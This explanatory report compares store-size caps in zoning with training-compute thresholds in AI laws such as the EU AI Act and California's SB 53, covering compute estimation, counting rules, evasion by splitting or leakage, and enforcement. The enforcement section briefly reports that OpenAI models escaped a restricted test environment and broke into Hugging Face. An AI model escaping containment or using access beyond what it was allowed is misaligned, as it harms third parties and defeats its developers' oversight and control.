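# Size Thresholds in AI Regulation and Zoning: Do They Track Harm, and Does Activity Move Around Them?

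## What a size threshold does

A size threshold is a fixed quantity above which legal duties apply. Lawmakers use them in nearly every field. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the governor's request, gives two American examples. Businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties under labour law, and the Federal Reserve scrutinises banks with $250 billion or more in assets more closely. The quantity is usually a measurable proxy for the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

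Store size caps are a simple case. In August 2001 the supervisors of Coconino County, Arizona, adopted a zoning ordinance that banned shops larger than 70,000 square feet (about 6,500 square metres). *Store Size Caps*, a catalogue of such rules by the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an advocacy group that favours them, lists their usual aims: less traffic, less strain on public infrastructure, and the survival of local shops and walkable town centres. Under the European Union's AI Act, a newer case, if a developer trains a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, regulators presume that the model poses "systemic risk" and the developer takes on extra duties. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication.

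Size thresholds use floor area or the amount of computation as a stand-in for harm, since neither is harmful in itself. Whether they work depends on how closely size tracks harm and whether the activity moves to units, methods or places that the rule does not cover. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, sets corresponding conditions for a training threshold: dangerous models must need large, monitored groups of computers to train, and any model that a developer can train below the threshold must remain harmless.

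### Why legislators choose a number

The alternative to a number is a judgment of harm. A town could forbid any shop that "unduly damages the town centre", and a parliament could forbid the release of any "unreasonably dangerous" model. Lawyers call an open-ended command like these a standard, and a command whose content is fixed in advance, such as a size threshold, a rule. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argued that rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work afterwards, both for people deciding how to act and for the judge or official who assesses what they did. Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to do what the law wants when they can easily find out what it requires. A number is therefore most attractive when the same question will come up many times.

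A size threshold is easy to check. An official can read floor area off a building plan. A developer can calculate training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, from the model's specifications or from records of hardware use. Outsiders may be able to check the compute figure too, since the companies that rent out computers know roughly how much work their machines did. The *California Report* treats this as a serious advantage and cites an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that a rule may have little effect if the regulated company alone decides whether the rule covers it.

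People can also know a project's size before they start it. A retailer knows a store's floor area before laying the foundation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that AI developers can estimate compute before training starts, because large runs are expensive and developers plan them carefully. A developer can test a model's abilities only once the model exists, and can observe its effects on the public only after release. This limits what a rule based on abilities or effects can demand, since a regulator cannot sensibly require a developer to choose training data carefully if the developer first learns that the rule applies after training has ended.

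A numerical threshold is harder for officials to apply arbitrarily. A uniform cap applies to the local grocer as well as Wal-Mart, and ILSR reports that the caps that ended up in court were the selective ones. Disputes in Turlock, California, and Frankenmuth, Michigan, were about which stores had to comply rather than the number itself. Turlock banned shops over 100,000 square feet only if they gave more than 5 percent of their space to groceries. Wal-Mart sued and lost in state and federal court. Frankenmuth barred shops over 65,000 square feet in one part of town. In 2009 a federal judge accepted the town's reasons for a cap but let an equal-protection claim go to trial, because those reasons supported a cap across the whole town and did not seem to explain why some areas were exempt.

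Finally, a numerical threshold can exempt small actors. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run cost about $7 million, and for a 10²⁶ FLOP run about $70 million, using an optimistic assumption about rental prices and excluding staff costs. Few startups or university groups spend that much on one model. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also argues that these thresholds let regulators target potentially dangerous systems without burdening small companies, academic institutions and individual researchers. Regulators also have fewer files to read. These benefits shrink over time if the threshold stays fixed, because computing gets cheaper and more developers can afford to exceed it.

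### Two kinds of error

According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), regulators can measure training compute reliably, but it may be a poor proxy for risk, while data on how people use a released model can reveal risk well but may be hard to collect. A rule based on a poor proxy catches large units that do no harm and misses small ones that do.

The table below shows both, using ten shops in an invented town that worries about traffic. The town considers a shop harmful if it adds more than 200 car trips in the busiest hour, and it sets its size threshold at 50,000 square feet.

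| Shop | Floor area (sq ft) | Added car trips in busiest hour | Harmful? | Covered? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol station shop | 4,000 | 260 | Yes | No | **Missed** |
| Bookshop | 6,000 | 20 | No | No | Correct |
| Pharmacy | 12,000 | 90 | No | No | Correct |
| Hardware shop | 20,000 | 70 | No | No | Correct |
| Discount grocer | 24,000 | 230 | Yes | No | **Missed** |
| Clothing shop | 35,000 | 110 | No | No | Correct |
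| Supermarket | 65,000 | 480 | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Furniture showroom | 90,000 | 40 | No | Yes | **Wrongly caught** |
| Home improvement store | 110,000 | 310 | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Supercentre | 180,000 | 800 | Yes | Yes | Correct |

Size is a decent guide here. The three busiest shops are all above the line, and seven of the ten results are correct. Moving the line changes which errors the town makes, but no position gives fewer than three. Raising it to 100,000 square feet exempts the furniture showroom but also the supermarket, so the town misses three harmful shops. Lowering it to 22,000 covers the discount grocer but also the clothing shop, so the town covers two harmless shops and misses one harmful one. To make fewer errors, the town needs a better proxy or a second look at individual shops.

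The same choice arises with AI models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that a compute threshold may exclude smaller models with harmful capabilities and overload evaluators with larger models that have only benign ones. Heim and Koessler describe the options a regulator had in 2024. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP was above nearly all existing models and would have caught only the next generation, at some risk of missing dangerous ones. A threshold between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP would have left a wide margin of safety but burdened developers whose models later proved harmless. For some harms, a compute threshold helps little wherever it is set. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a commentary that defends compute thresholds, concedes that they are poorly suited to problems such as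 non-consensual sexual imagery and racial bias.

The European Court of Justice has ruled against size thresholds that could miss harmful projects. EU law requires an environmental assessment of projects likely to have significant effects on the environment, and those effects may arise from a project's nature, size or location, according to a case summary by InforMEA, a database of environmental law. Ireland had exempted certain types of project below a fixed size. The European Commission challenged the exemptions and won in *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (1999), Case C-392/96. edie, an environmental news service, reported the court's reasoning that even a small project can do significant damage in a particularly sensitive place, and that such thresholds ignore the cumulative effect of many projects. The Irish Times' *Tougher laws to follow ruling on environment* adds that the Commission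 had to prove only that the legislation was defective, not that damage had occurred. The case is therefore good authority that size alone can be the wrong test, but it does not show how many harmful projects the Irish thresholds let through.

### Caps, triggers and filters

How much an error costs depends on what happens to a unit above the line. Legislators use thresholds in three ways.

A **cap** forbids anything above the threshold, as Coconino County's 70,000-square-foot limit does. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes something similar for AI, with compute thresholds as part of a system for pausing development. It argues that tests for dangerous capabilities cannot reveal a failure that nobody knows to test for, so a pause needs some cruder signal.

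A **trigger** lets the larger unit go ahead but attaches duties. In 2002 Northampton, Massachusetts, required developers of shops larger than 20,000 square feet to either build pedestrian-friendly two-storey buildings along the street or pay a fee of $5 per square foot. The EU's AI Act also works largely as a trigger. A developer whose model is above the threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

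A **filter** selects cases for closer study, and the outcome depends on that study. Coconino County's ordinance had both a cap and a filter, which required a conditional use permit for shops larger than 25,000 square feet. EU member states may similarly combine thresholds with case-by-case examination under environmental law, according to Ireland's Department of Housing. The AI Act's threshold is also partly a filter, because the developer of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP may try to show that the model poses no systemic risk.

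Under a cap, nobody builds the furniture showroom described earlier, and the town loses a harmless shop. Under a trigger like Northampton's, the owner pays a fee for traffic that never comes. Under a filter, the owner pays for a traffic study and a hearing, then gets the permit. The threshold wrongly catches the showroom in all three cases, but the filter's study and hearing give somebody the chance to correct the error.

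For this reason, most writers on AI thresholds want to use training compute as a filter. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that compute is too imperfect a proxy to determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. They would use it to select models for scrutiny and some precautionary measures, with tests of the model's capabilities as the main trigger for further safety measures. Heim and Koessler state the general principle that cruder proxies should carry less burdensome and less final requirements, and that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds. Many towns adopted a similar arrangement. Taos, New Mexico, required a special permit for shops above 30,000 square feet and banned those above 80,000. Tuolumne County, California, set conditions from 25,000 square feet and a ban above 60,000.

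A filter does much less about missed units. The discount grocer at 24,000 square feet never reaches a hearing, however good the hearings are. A legislator can lower the threshold, which is easier to defend when a unit caught by mistake only has to be studied, but someone has to do the extra studies. If the regulator lacks the staff, the reviews may become a formality, or take so long that the filter acts like a cap.

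### What a training threshold counts

The AI models these laws cover are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts step by step as it processes data. **Pre-training** is the first and usually the largest round of adjustment, in which the model learns from a broad mass of text or other material. **Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model, for example to make it follow instructions or specialise in one subject. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took around 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, though it took about 14 percent in one case and about 200 percent for a small robotics model, which was an outlier. **Inference** is the use of the finished model. Every answer takes some computing, and working through a long problem takes more. The training thresholds don't count this computing, and *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed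 the existing regimes and found none that attaches an obligation to inference.

FLOP here means a total number of operations, not a speed. The two are easy to confuse because engineers rate chips by operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, it completes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. To reach 10²⁵, a developer would need more than 50,000 of these chips for a week, or about 1,000 for a year. Speed alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model crosses the threshold, since a slower group of chips can reach it by running for longer.

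### What happens around the line

A threshold often creates a **notch**, where a tiny increase in size brings a large new burden. If Northampton's fee applied to the whole floor area, a shop of exactly 20,000 square feet owed nothing and a slightly larger one owed about $100,000. Some builders who wanted a little more space would give it up to avoid the fee. Across many builders, this produces **bunching**, meaning more units just below the threshold than there would be without it.

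**Splitting** means dividing one project into parts that are each below the threshold, as when Wal-Mart proposed two adjacent stores in Calvert County, Maryland. Many ordinances address this with an aggregation rule, which adds related parts together and compares the total with the threshold.

**Leakage** is the increase in uncovered activity that a rule causes, as a share of the decrease in covered activity. If a size cap prevents 100,000 square feet of large shops but leads developers to build an extra 40,000 square feet of small shops, or of large shops across the county line, leakage is 40 percent.

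A legislator cannot tell from that figure whether the rule has failed. ILSR counts it as a success when a chain designs a smaller store to fit under a cap, because the town wanted smaller stores. But a large store built just across the county line may put the same traffic on the same road. Heim and Koessler make the optimistic case for AI, arguing that a developer who cuts training compute to stay below the threshold generally ends up with a less capable, and so less dangerous, model. They limit the claim to a given model design and training method. A developer who can reach the same capability another way avoids the duties without reducing the risk.

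## The AI thresholds now in law and how compute is counted

The European Union, South Korea and three American states have written training-compute thresholds into law. South Korea and the states chose 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models at 10²⁵, and the European Commission, which enforces those duties, treats 10²³ as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The table lists these thresholds as of early October 2026, along with two earlier American measures that have no legal force.

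| Instrument | Threshold | What it covers | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, lower line (Commission guidelines) | More than 10²³ FLOP | Models that generate language, or images or video from text | Likely status as a general-purpose model: documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content | Duties apply since 2 August 2025; Commission can enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
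| EU AI Act, upper line | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | General-purpose models | Presumption of systemic risk: notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Same dates |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Foundation models | Transparency report, incident reports; a published safety framework for high-revenue companies | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | Foundation models | Much as in California, with faster incident reports and a filed disclosure statement for high-revenue companies | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
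| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Foundation models | Much as in California, with faster incident reports and independent audits for high-revenue companies | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act and decree | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, plus further criteria | AI systems | Safety and incident-response duties | In force since 22 January 2026, with a reported grace period |
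| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for mainly biological-sequence data | AI models | Reports to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | AI models | Safety protocol, means of shutting the model down, audits | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |

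### What each number decides

In American state law, the amount of compute used in training determines whether a model is covered. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The law aims at catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. But a model above the threshold is covered even if its developer shows that it poses no such risk, and officials cannot extend the definition to a dangerous model below it. In the bill's findings, the legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose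 significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

For a model to be covered, New York's original RAISE Act required both 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, but the final version adopts California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats that definition almost word for word but exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

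Illinois followed with a law signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the thresholds closely follow those of the other two states. The main addition is a compulsory audit by an independent third party. The annual audits start in 2028 in the version that senators considered in May, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026).

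South Korea combines a compute threshold with other criteria. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* describes a draft under which a system must have used at least 10²⁶ FLOP in training and also meet criteria set by the Minister of Science and ICT, who considers the state of the technology and the degree of risk. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* reports that the safety duties apply only to a system that meets every criterion, including that it represents the state of the art. (ZwillGen gives the compute figure "per second", but the draft decree counts a cumulative total.) The extra criteria reduce the number of harmless models the law covers, but they can't extend it to a dangerous model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. In January 2026 the Korean government believed that no existing model qualified, according to a news story reposted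 in Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*.

The EU's thresholds are the most flexible because officials can correct them when they wrongly include or exclude a model. The Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer can rebut this presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

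The 10²³ FLOP threshold is looser still. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), rather than the Act, introduced it as an "indicative criterion", because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model depends on how many different tasks the model can perform competently, and developers needed something simpler to check. A system that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its developer used 10²⁴ FLOP to train it, and a model below 10²³ is general-purpose if it handles a wide range of tasks well.

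The Commission's consultation draft suggested a lower figure, 10²², according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission explained that it had based this figure partly on models that academic groups and research non-profits had trained purely for research, and it did not consider those models representative of the ones the Act should cover. The higher figure still covers many models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites a count by Epoch AI, a research organisation, of at least 201 models trained with that much compute and another 126 that may have been.

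The 10²⁶ figure goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois threshold matches the order's. The order required developers above the threshold to report their training activities, security measures and safety test results to the federal government. For models trained mainly on biological-sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The order also covered computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that capacity, running at full speed, would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

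SB 1047, the first California bill, combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a cost condition and would have imposed heavier duties than SB 53 does. After the governor vetoed SB 1047, its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, proposed the transparency bill that became SB 53 (MultiState, *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*).

### Estimating training compute

For many language models, anyone who knows two numbers can estimate training compute on a pocket calculator. The formula is

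C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the developer trained the model on. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 comes from the two stages of training. In the forward pass, the model processes a token, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about 4 more.

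Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is about 380 times the Commission's 10²³ threshold and 3.8 times the 10²⁵ threshold, but only 38 percent of 10²⁶. The EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk, while the laws of California, New York, Illinois and South Korea do not cover it. Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 would not have covered it either. To exceed 10²⁶ with the same number of parameters, Meta would have needed more than 41 trillion tokens.

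The Commission recommends the formula only for some large "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so multiplying by the full count would overstate their training compute. The formula will give too low a figure if a developer counts the tokens from the main training run but forgets those from later rounds of training.

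A developer can also work from hardware records. The Commission's formula for this is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is their peak speed in operations per second and U is the share of that peak they actually achieved. One of the Commission's examples is an image generator whose developer used 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. At a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50 percent utilisation, this comes to about 10²³ FLOP. Utilisation matters a good deal. The earlier figure of about 1,000 A100s running for a year to reach 10²⁵ assumed full speed, and at 50 percent the developer would need about 2,000.

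Both methods count the computation used in training rather than the size of the finished model, so a smaller model can exceed a threshold that a larger one does not. Among the unnamed models the Commission used to justify its lower threshold, one with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, below the threshold. Another with only 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10²³, above it, because its developer trained it on about eleven times as many tokens.

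A developer may use either method, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30 percent. The margin makes no difference for Llama 3.1 405B, since anything from 2.7 to 4.9 × 10²⁵ is on the same side of every threshold, but it matters for models close to one. A developer that estimates 9 × 10²⁴ may have used anything from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵, so an acceptable estimate can put a model on the wrong side of the 10²⁵ threshold.

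### What goes into the total

In addition to the main training run, developers now generate artificial training text, fine-tune the model, train it on practice problems and test it. The compute total depends on which of these activities count.

The EU's approach to counting compute starts with Recital 111 of the AI Act. A recital is an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret a law but does not itself impose duties. Recital 111 treats training compute as cumulative and includes all "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission turned this into a general rule for the 10²⁵ threshold, under which developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. For models without systemic risk, including at the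 10²³ threshold, developers count only compute that directly contributed to changing the parameters.

**Synthetic data** is text or other material that an AI model generates for use in training. If the data is not publicly accessible, the developer must count the computing used to generate it, including any data it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The computing for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find the best 10. If the data is publicly accessible, the developer need not count the computing used to generate it, because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

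**Reinforcement learning** has a model attempt tasks, then adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that score well. Because this changes the parameters, it counts under the Commission's general rule. The compute used to generate the attempts, including failed ones, should arguably count too, for the same reason that discarded samples do. But developers may leave out the compute used to train a reward model, a separate model that only scores the attempts.

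**Discarded runs** mostly fall outside the total. The Commission excludes computing that helps the model only through what people learn from it. Its examples are exploratory research that leads to better training techniques and failed experiments in generating synthetic data. An abandoned training run seems to fit this description if the developer starts again from scratch. If the developer restarts from a saved copy of the abandoned model, the computing used to train that copy should count, because the Commission includes the training of any existing parameters built into a new model.

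Developers may also leave out the compute used for evaluations and for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. When they train a model on the outputs of a "parent" model, a method called distillation, they may leave out the compute originally used to train the parent.

The table below applies these rules to an invented developer, whose model has 100 billion parameters and saw 14 trillion tokens in pre-training.

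| Computing | FLOP | Counts toward 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned first run, nothing reused | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | Probably not |
| Pre-training | 8.4 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Training a reward model | 0.2 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Safety testing | 0.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| **Total counted** | **1.08 × 10²⁵** | **Above the line** |

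The developer used 1.33 × 10²⁵ FLOP in all, of which 1.08 × 10²⁵ counts toward the threshold. Pre-training alone would have left the model below the threshold. If the same synthetic data had been publicly accessible, the counted total would have been 9.6 × 10²⁴, also below the threshold, and the model would have been the same.

The Commission expects developers to monitor compute over a model's whole lifecycle, starting with the large pre-training run and including work after release, although Recital 111 refers to activities before deployment. Further development by the same company counts as part of the same model, so renaming an updated version does not restart the count. Other companies that modify the model face a separate test. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* summarises that test as whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

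The American states use a shorter rule. In California and New York, and in the May version of the Illinois bill, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The rule names reinforcement learning but not synthetic data or abandoned runs. A regulator could argue that generating private training data is part of the original run, since the legislators wrote that the total "shall include" the listed items, not that it consists only of them. A developer could answer that the list covers training, and that generating the data comes before training. The states also count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer cannot lower its total by switching to integer arithmetic. The Commission counts every floating-point operation equally, whatever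 its numerical precision, so using lower precision does not reduce the total either.

The Commission's guidelines show how it will enforce the Act, but they do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines as technology and experience require, but in May 2026 the July 2025 text was still the only version on its publication page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

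### Who counts, and when

Developers count their own compute. In the EU, the Commission expects them to estimate the cumulative total before pre-training begins, because companies plan large runs in advance. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. If the estimate is lower, the developer must track actual use and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. A company planning a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's would therefore have to notify the Commission before training started.

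The notification must give the amount of compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and describe how the developer estimated it, including any approximations. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and impose a fine. The Commission can also check, to some extent, a figure just below the threshold, because developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and provide it on request. Developers who release a model under an open-source licence may be exempt from this requirement.

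The California and New York laws cover a developer once it starts training a model with the intention of using more than 10²⁶ operations, but they don't require it to report the figure. The transparency report that accompanies a new model in California covers the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, among other things, but not training compute. New York will also require large companies to file a disclosure statement with a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The statement must give the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, and the office may ask for more. A company that calculates its total as slightly below 10²⁶ files nothing under either law, so no official routinely sees the calculation. The *California Report* warned about a similar weakness, though here investigators can reconstruct the figure afterwards from hardware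 records.

### Contesting the presumption

An EU developer that thinks its model should not be classed with those above the threshold must send its arguments with the notification. The developer has the burden of proof, and the Commission will assess whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Relevant evidence includes benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished, and the model's design, data and training methods. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP has a better chance than one at 5 × 10²⁵.

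A model is compared with the most advanced models at the time of notification, a standard that rises as the technology improves. A developer that trains a model at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP when its rivals use far more may be able to show that its model is well behind theirs. It cannot argue that its safety measures have made a capable model harmless, because the Commission considers that such a model still poses systemic risks and that the safety measures are part of what the developer must do about them.

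The duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, even if the developer contests the presumption, and they end only when the Commission tells the developer that it has accepted the arguments. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send a draft decision, give the developer access to its file and hear its response. Even after an acceptance, the developer must notify again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission may still designate the model on other grounds. A developer whose model the Commission has designated on those grounds can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

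This procedure is a more burdensome filter for an AI developer than a traffic study is for a shop owner. The shop owner waits for the permit before building, but the developer has to evaluate the model and reduce its risks while the Commission is still deciding whether those duties should apply.

### Enforcement so far

The EU duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require developers to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that these powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and that the Commission can fine a company just for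 refusing an information request. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Two months into the new powers, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported complaints about the pace of enforcement but no fines. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was not at the level he would like. The newsletter also summarises a New York Times investigation, which found that staffing and budget constraints had hampered the work and that the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these rules, had only about 40 people in its safety unit.

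The Times investigation also reported that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It was unclear whether the AI Act could be enforced over the breach, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The Commission's guidelines give some support for enforcement, since they start the model's lifecycle, and with it the duty to assess and reduce risks, at the beginning of pre-training. No choice of threshold would solve this problem. A compute threshold can identify the model early, but this is of limited use if the developer's duties do not clearly cover what the model does before release.

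California's Attorney General has been able to enforce SB 53 since January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 53*. South Korea planned a grace period of at least a year from January 2026, during which officials would advise companies rather than investigate or penalise them, according to CoinGeek's *South Korea AI Act comes into force with safety measures*. From 1 January 2027, New York will be able to fine large companies up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Illinois law takes effect the same day.

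## How well size tracks harm

For a size threshold to track harm, size must predict some effect, such as the number of people a shop draws or what an AI model can do, and that effect must predict the harm legislators want to prevent. Either relationship can fail. A very large shop may draw few customers, and a busy shop may cause little congestion if the road beside it has plenty of spare capacity.

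### Large shops and town centres

Spain's retail laws give economists a good way to study how large shops affect small ones. In 1996 the Spanish parliament required anyone opening a store of at least 2,500 square metres to get a licence from the regional government as well as the usual one from the town. Nine of the 17 regions then lowered the size limit for towns with fewer than 10,000 inhabitants, to 400 square metres in the Balearic Islands, 1,500 in Madrid and between those figures in the other seven.

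A town of 9,800 people is much like a town of 10,200, but a supermarket chain could open a large store more easily in the second. Sanchez-Vidal (2019), in *Retail Shocks and City Structure*, used this difference to measure how large stores affected their competitors. The study compared towns just above and just below the population cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity. Comparing towns with and without large stores would have been misleading, because chains may choose towns that differ in other ways that matter to small shops. Between 2003 and 2011, towns just above the cut-off had 0.3 to 0.4 more large-store openings each than towns just below it. Education, unemployment and the other local characteristics in the study did not jump at the cut-off, so any jump in grocery closures there probably came from the extra stores.

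Three years after a large store opened, the town had lost around 15 percent of its grocery stores, or eight to nine shops. Sanchez-Vidal's preferred estimate is a loss of 7.7 shops, with a standard error of 4.1 and a 95 percent confidence interval from about 16 shops lost to roughly none. A slightly simpler version gives 8.6 and just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. The estimates for four to six years after an opening are larger and statistically firmer, but they exclude the regions that adopted the stricter limits late. The evidence that large stores close grocers is therefore reasonably good, though it is weaker for the exact share.

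Whether these closures count as harm depends on what the town wanted to protect. Over the same three years, about 12 other shops opened, more than half of them selling furniture, appliances and other goods for the home, and the total number of shops did not change measurably. A town therefore had reason to keep large stores out if it wanted to save its family grocers, but not if it feared empty shopfronts. Sanchez-Vidal roughly estimated that a town lost about 18 jobs when the grocers closed and gained about 42 from the new store.

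The harm also varied among large stores. Each one within two kilometres of the town hall caused about ten grocers to close, while those further out had no significant effect. Conventional supermarkets, which sold the same brands as the grocers, caused about ten closures each, and discount supermarkets caused almost none. A floor-area limit treats these stores alike. A rule based on location and type of goods would have matched the harm better, at least if the harm was the loss of grocers.

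The study offers little evidence about where a size limit should be. It compares towns with more and fewer large stores but does not test whether a store of 1,200 square metres does more damage than one of 900. It also does not measure traffic, the harm many American caps were meant to reduce.

### Data centres

Floor area is a reasonable measure of a shop's effect on its neighbours because a larger shop draws more customers, many of whom arrive by car. A data centre has few visitors. Its neighbours mostly notice the cooling equipment, backup generators and power lines, and the scale of these depends on how much electricity the computers inside draw.

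Suppose two buildings each have 100,000 square feet of floor area. One holds older equipment that draws 50 watts per square foot, or 5 megawatts in total, and the other holds densely packed AI chips that draw 750 watts per square foot, or 75 megawatts. A floor-area threshold would apply equally to both, although the second puts 15 times as much load on the grid.

Texas uses electrical load as its measure of size. Senate Bill 6, which the governor signed in June 2025, sets duties for electricity customers that want a new connection of 75 megawatts or more at a single site. Among other requirements, they must pay for a study of their effect on the grid, and the grid operator can make newly connected sites cut their consumption in an emergency. Load is a close proxy for the harm, because a grid fails when demand exceeds supply, but it is imperfect, since a data centre that shuts down during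 peak hours strains the grid less than one that runs constantly.

Load is a poorer guide to what a neighbourhood experiences. A 20-megawatt site with noisy fans next to houses may bother more people than a 75-megawatt site on an industrial estate. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, now relies on case-by-case review. In March 2025 its supervisors ended the automatic right to build them in certain zones, so new proposals generally need the board's approval whatever their size.

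Electrical load is also a poor substitute for training compute. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that load is easy to check because large sites already have electricity meters, but that a meter cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Small training runs would be hard to notice. Training BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, used an average of about 150 kilowatts, or 0.2 percent of the Texas threshold.

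### From training compute to risk

For AI models, the chain from size to harm has an extra step. Heim and Koessler describe training compute as a proxy for a model's loss, loss as a proxy for its capabilities, and capabilities as a proxy for risk. Loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are, so it goes up when a language model gives a low probability to the word that comes next.

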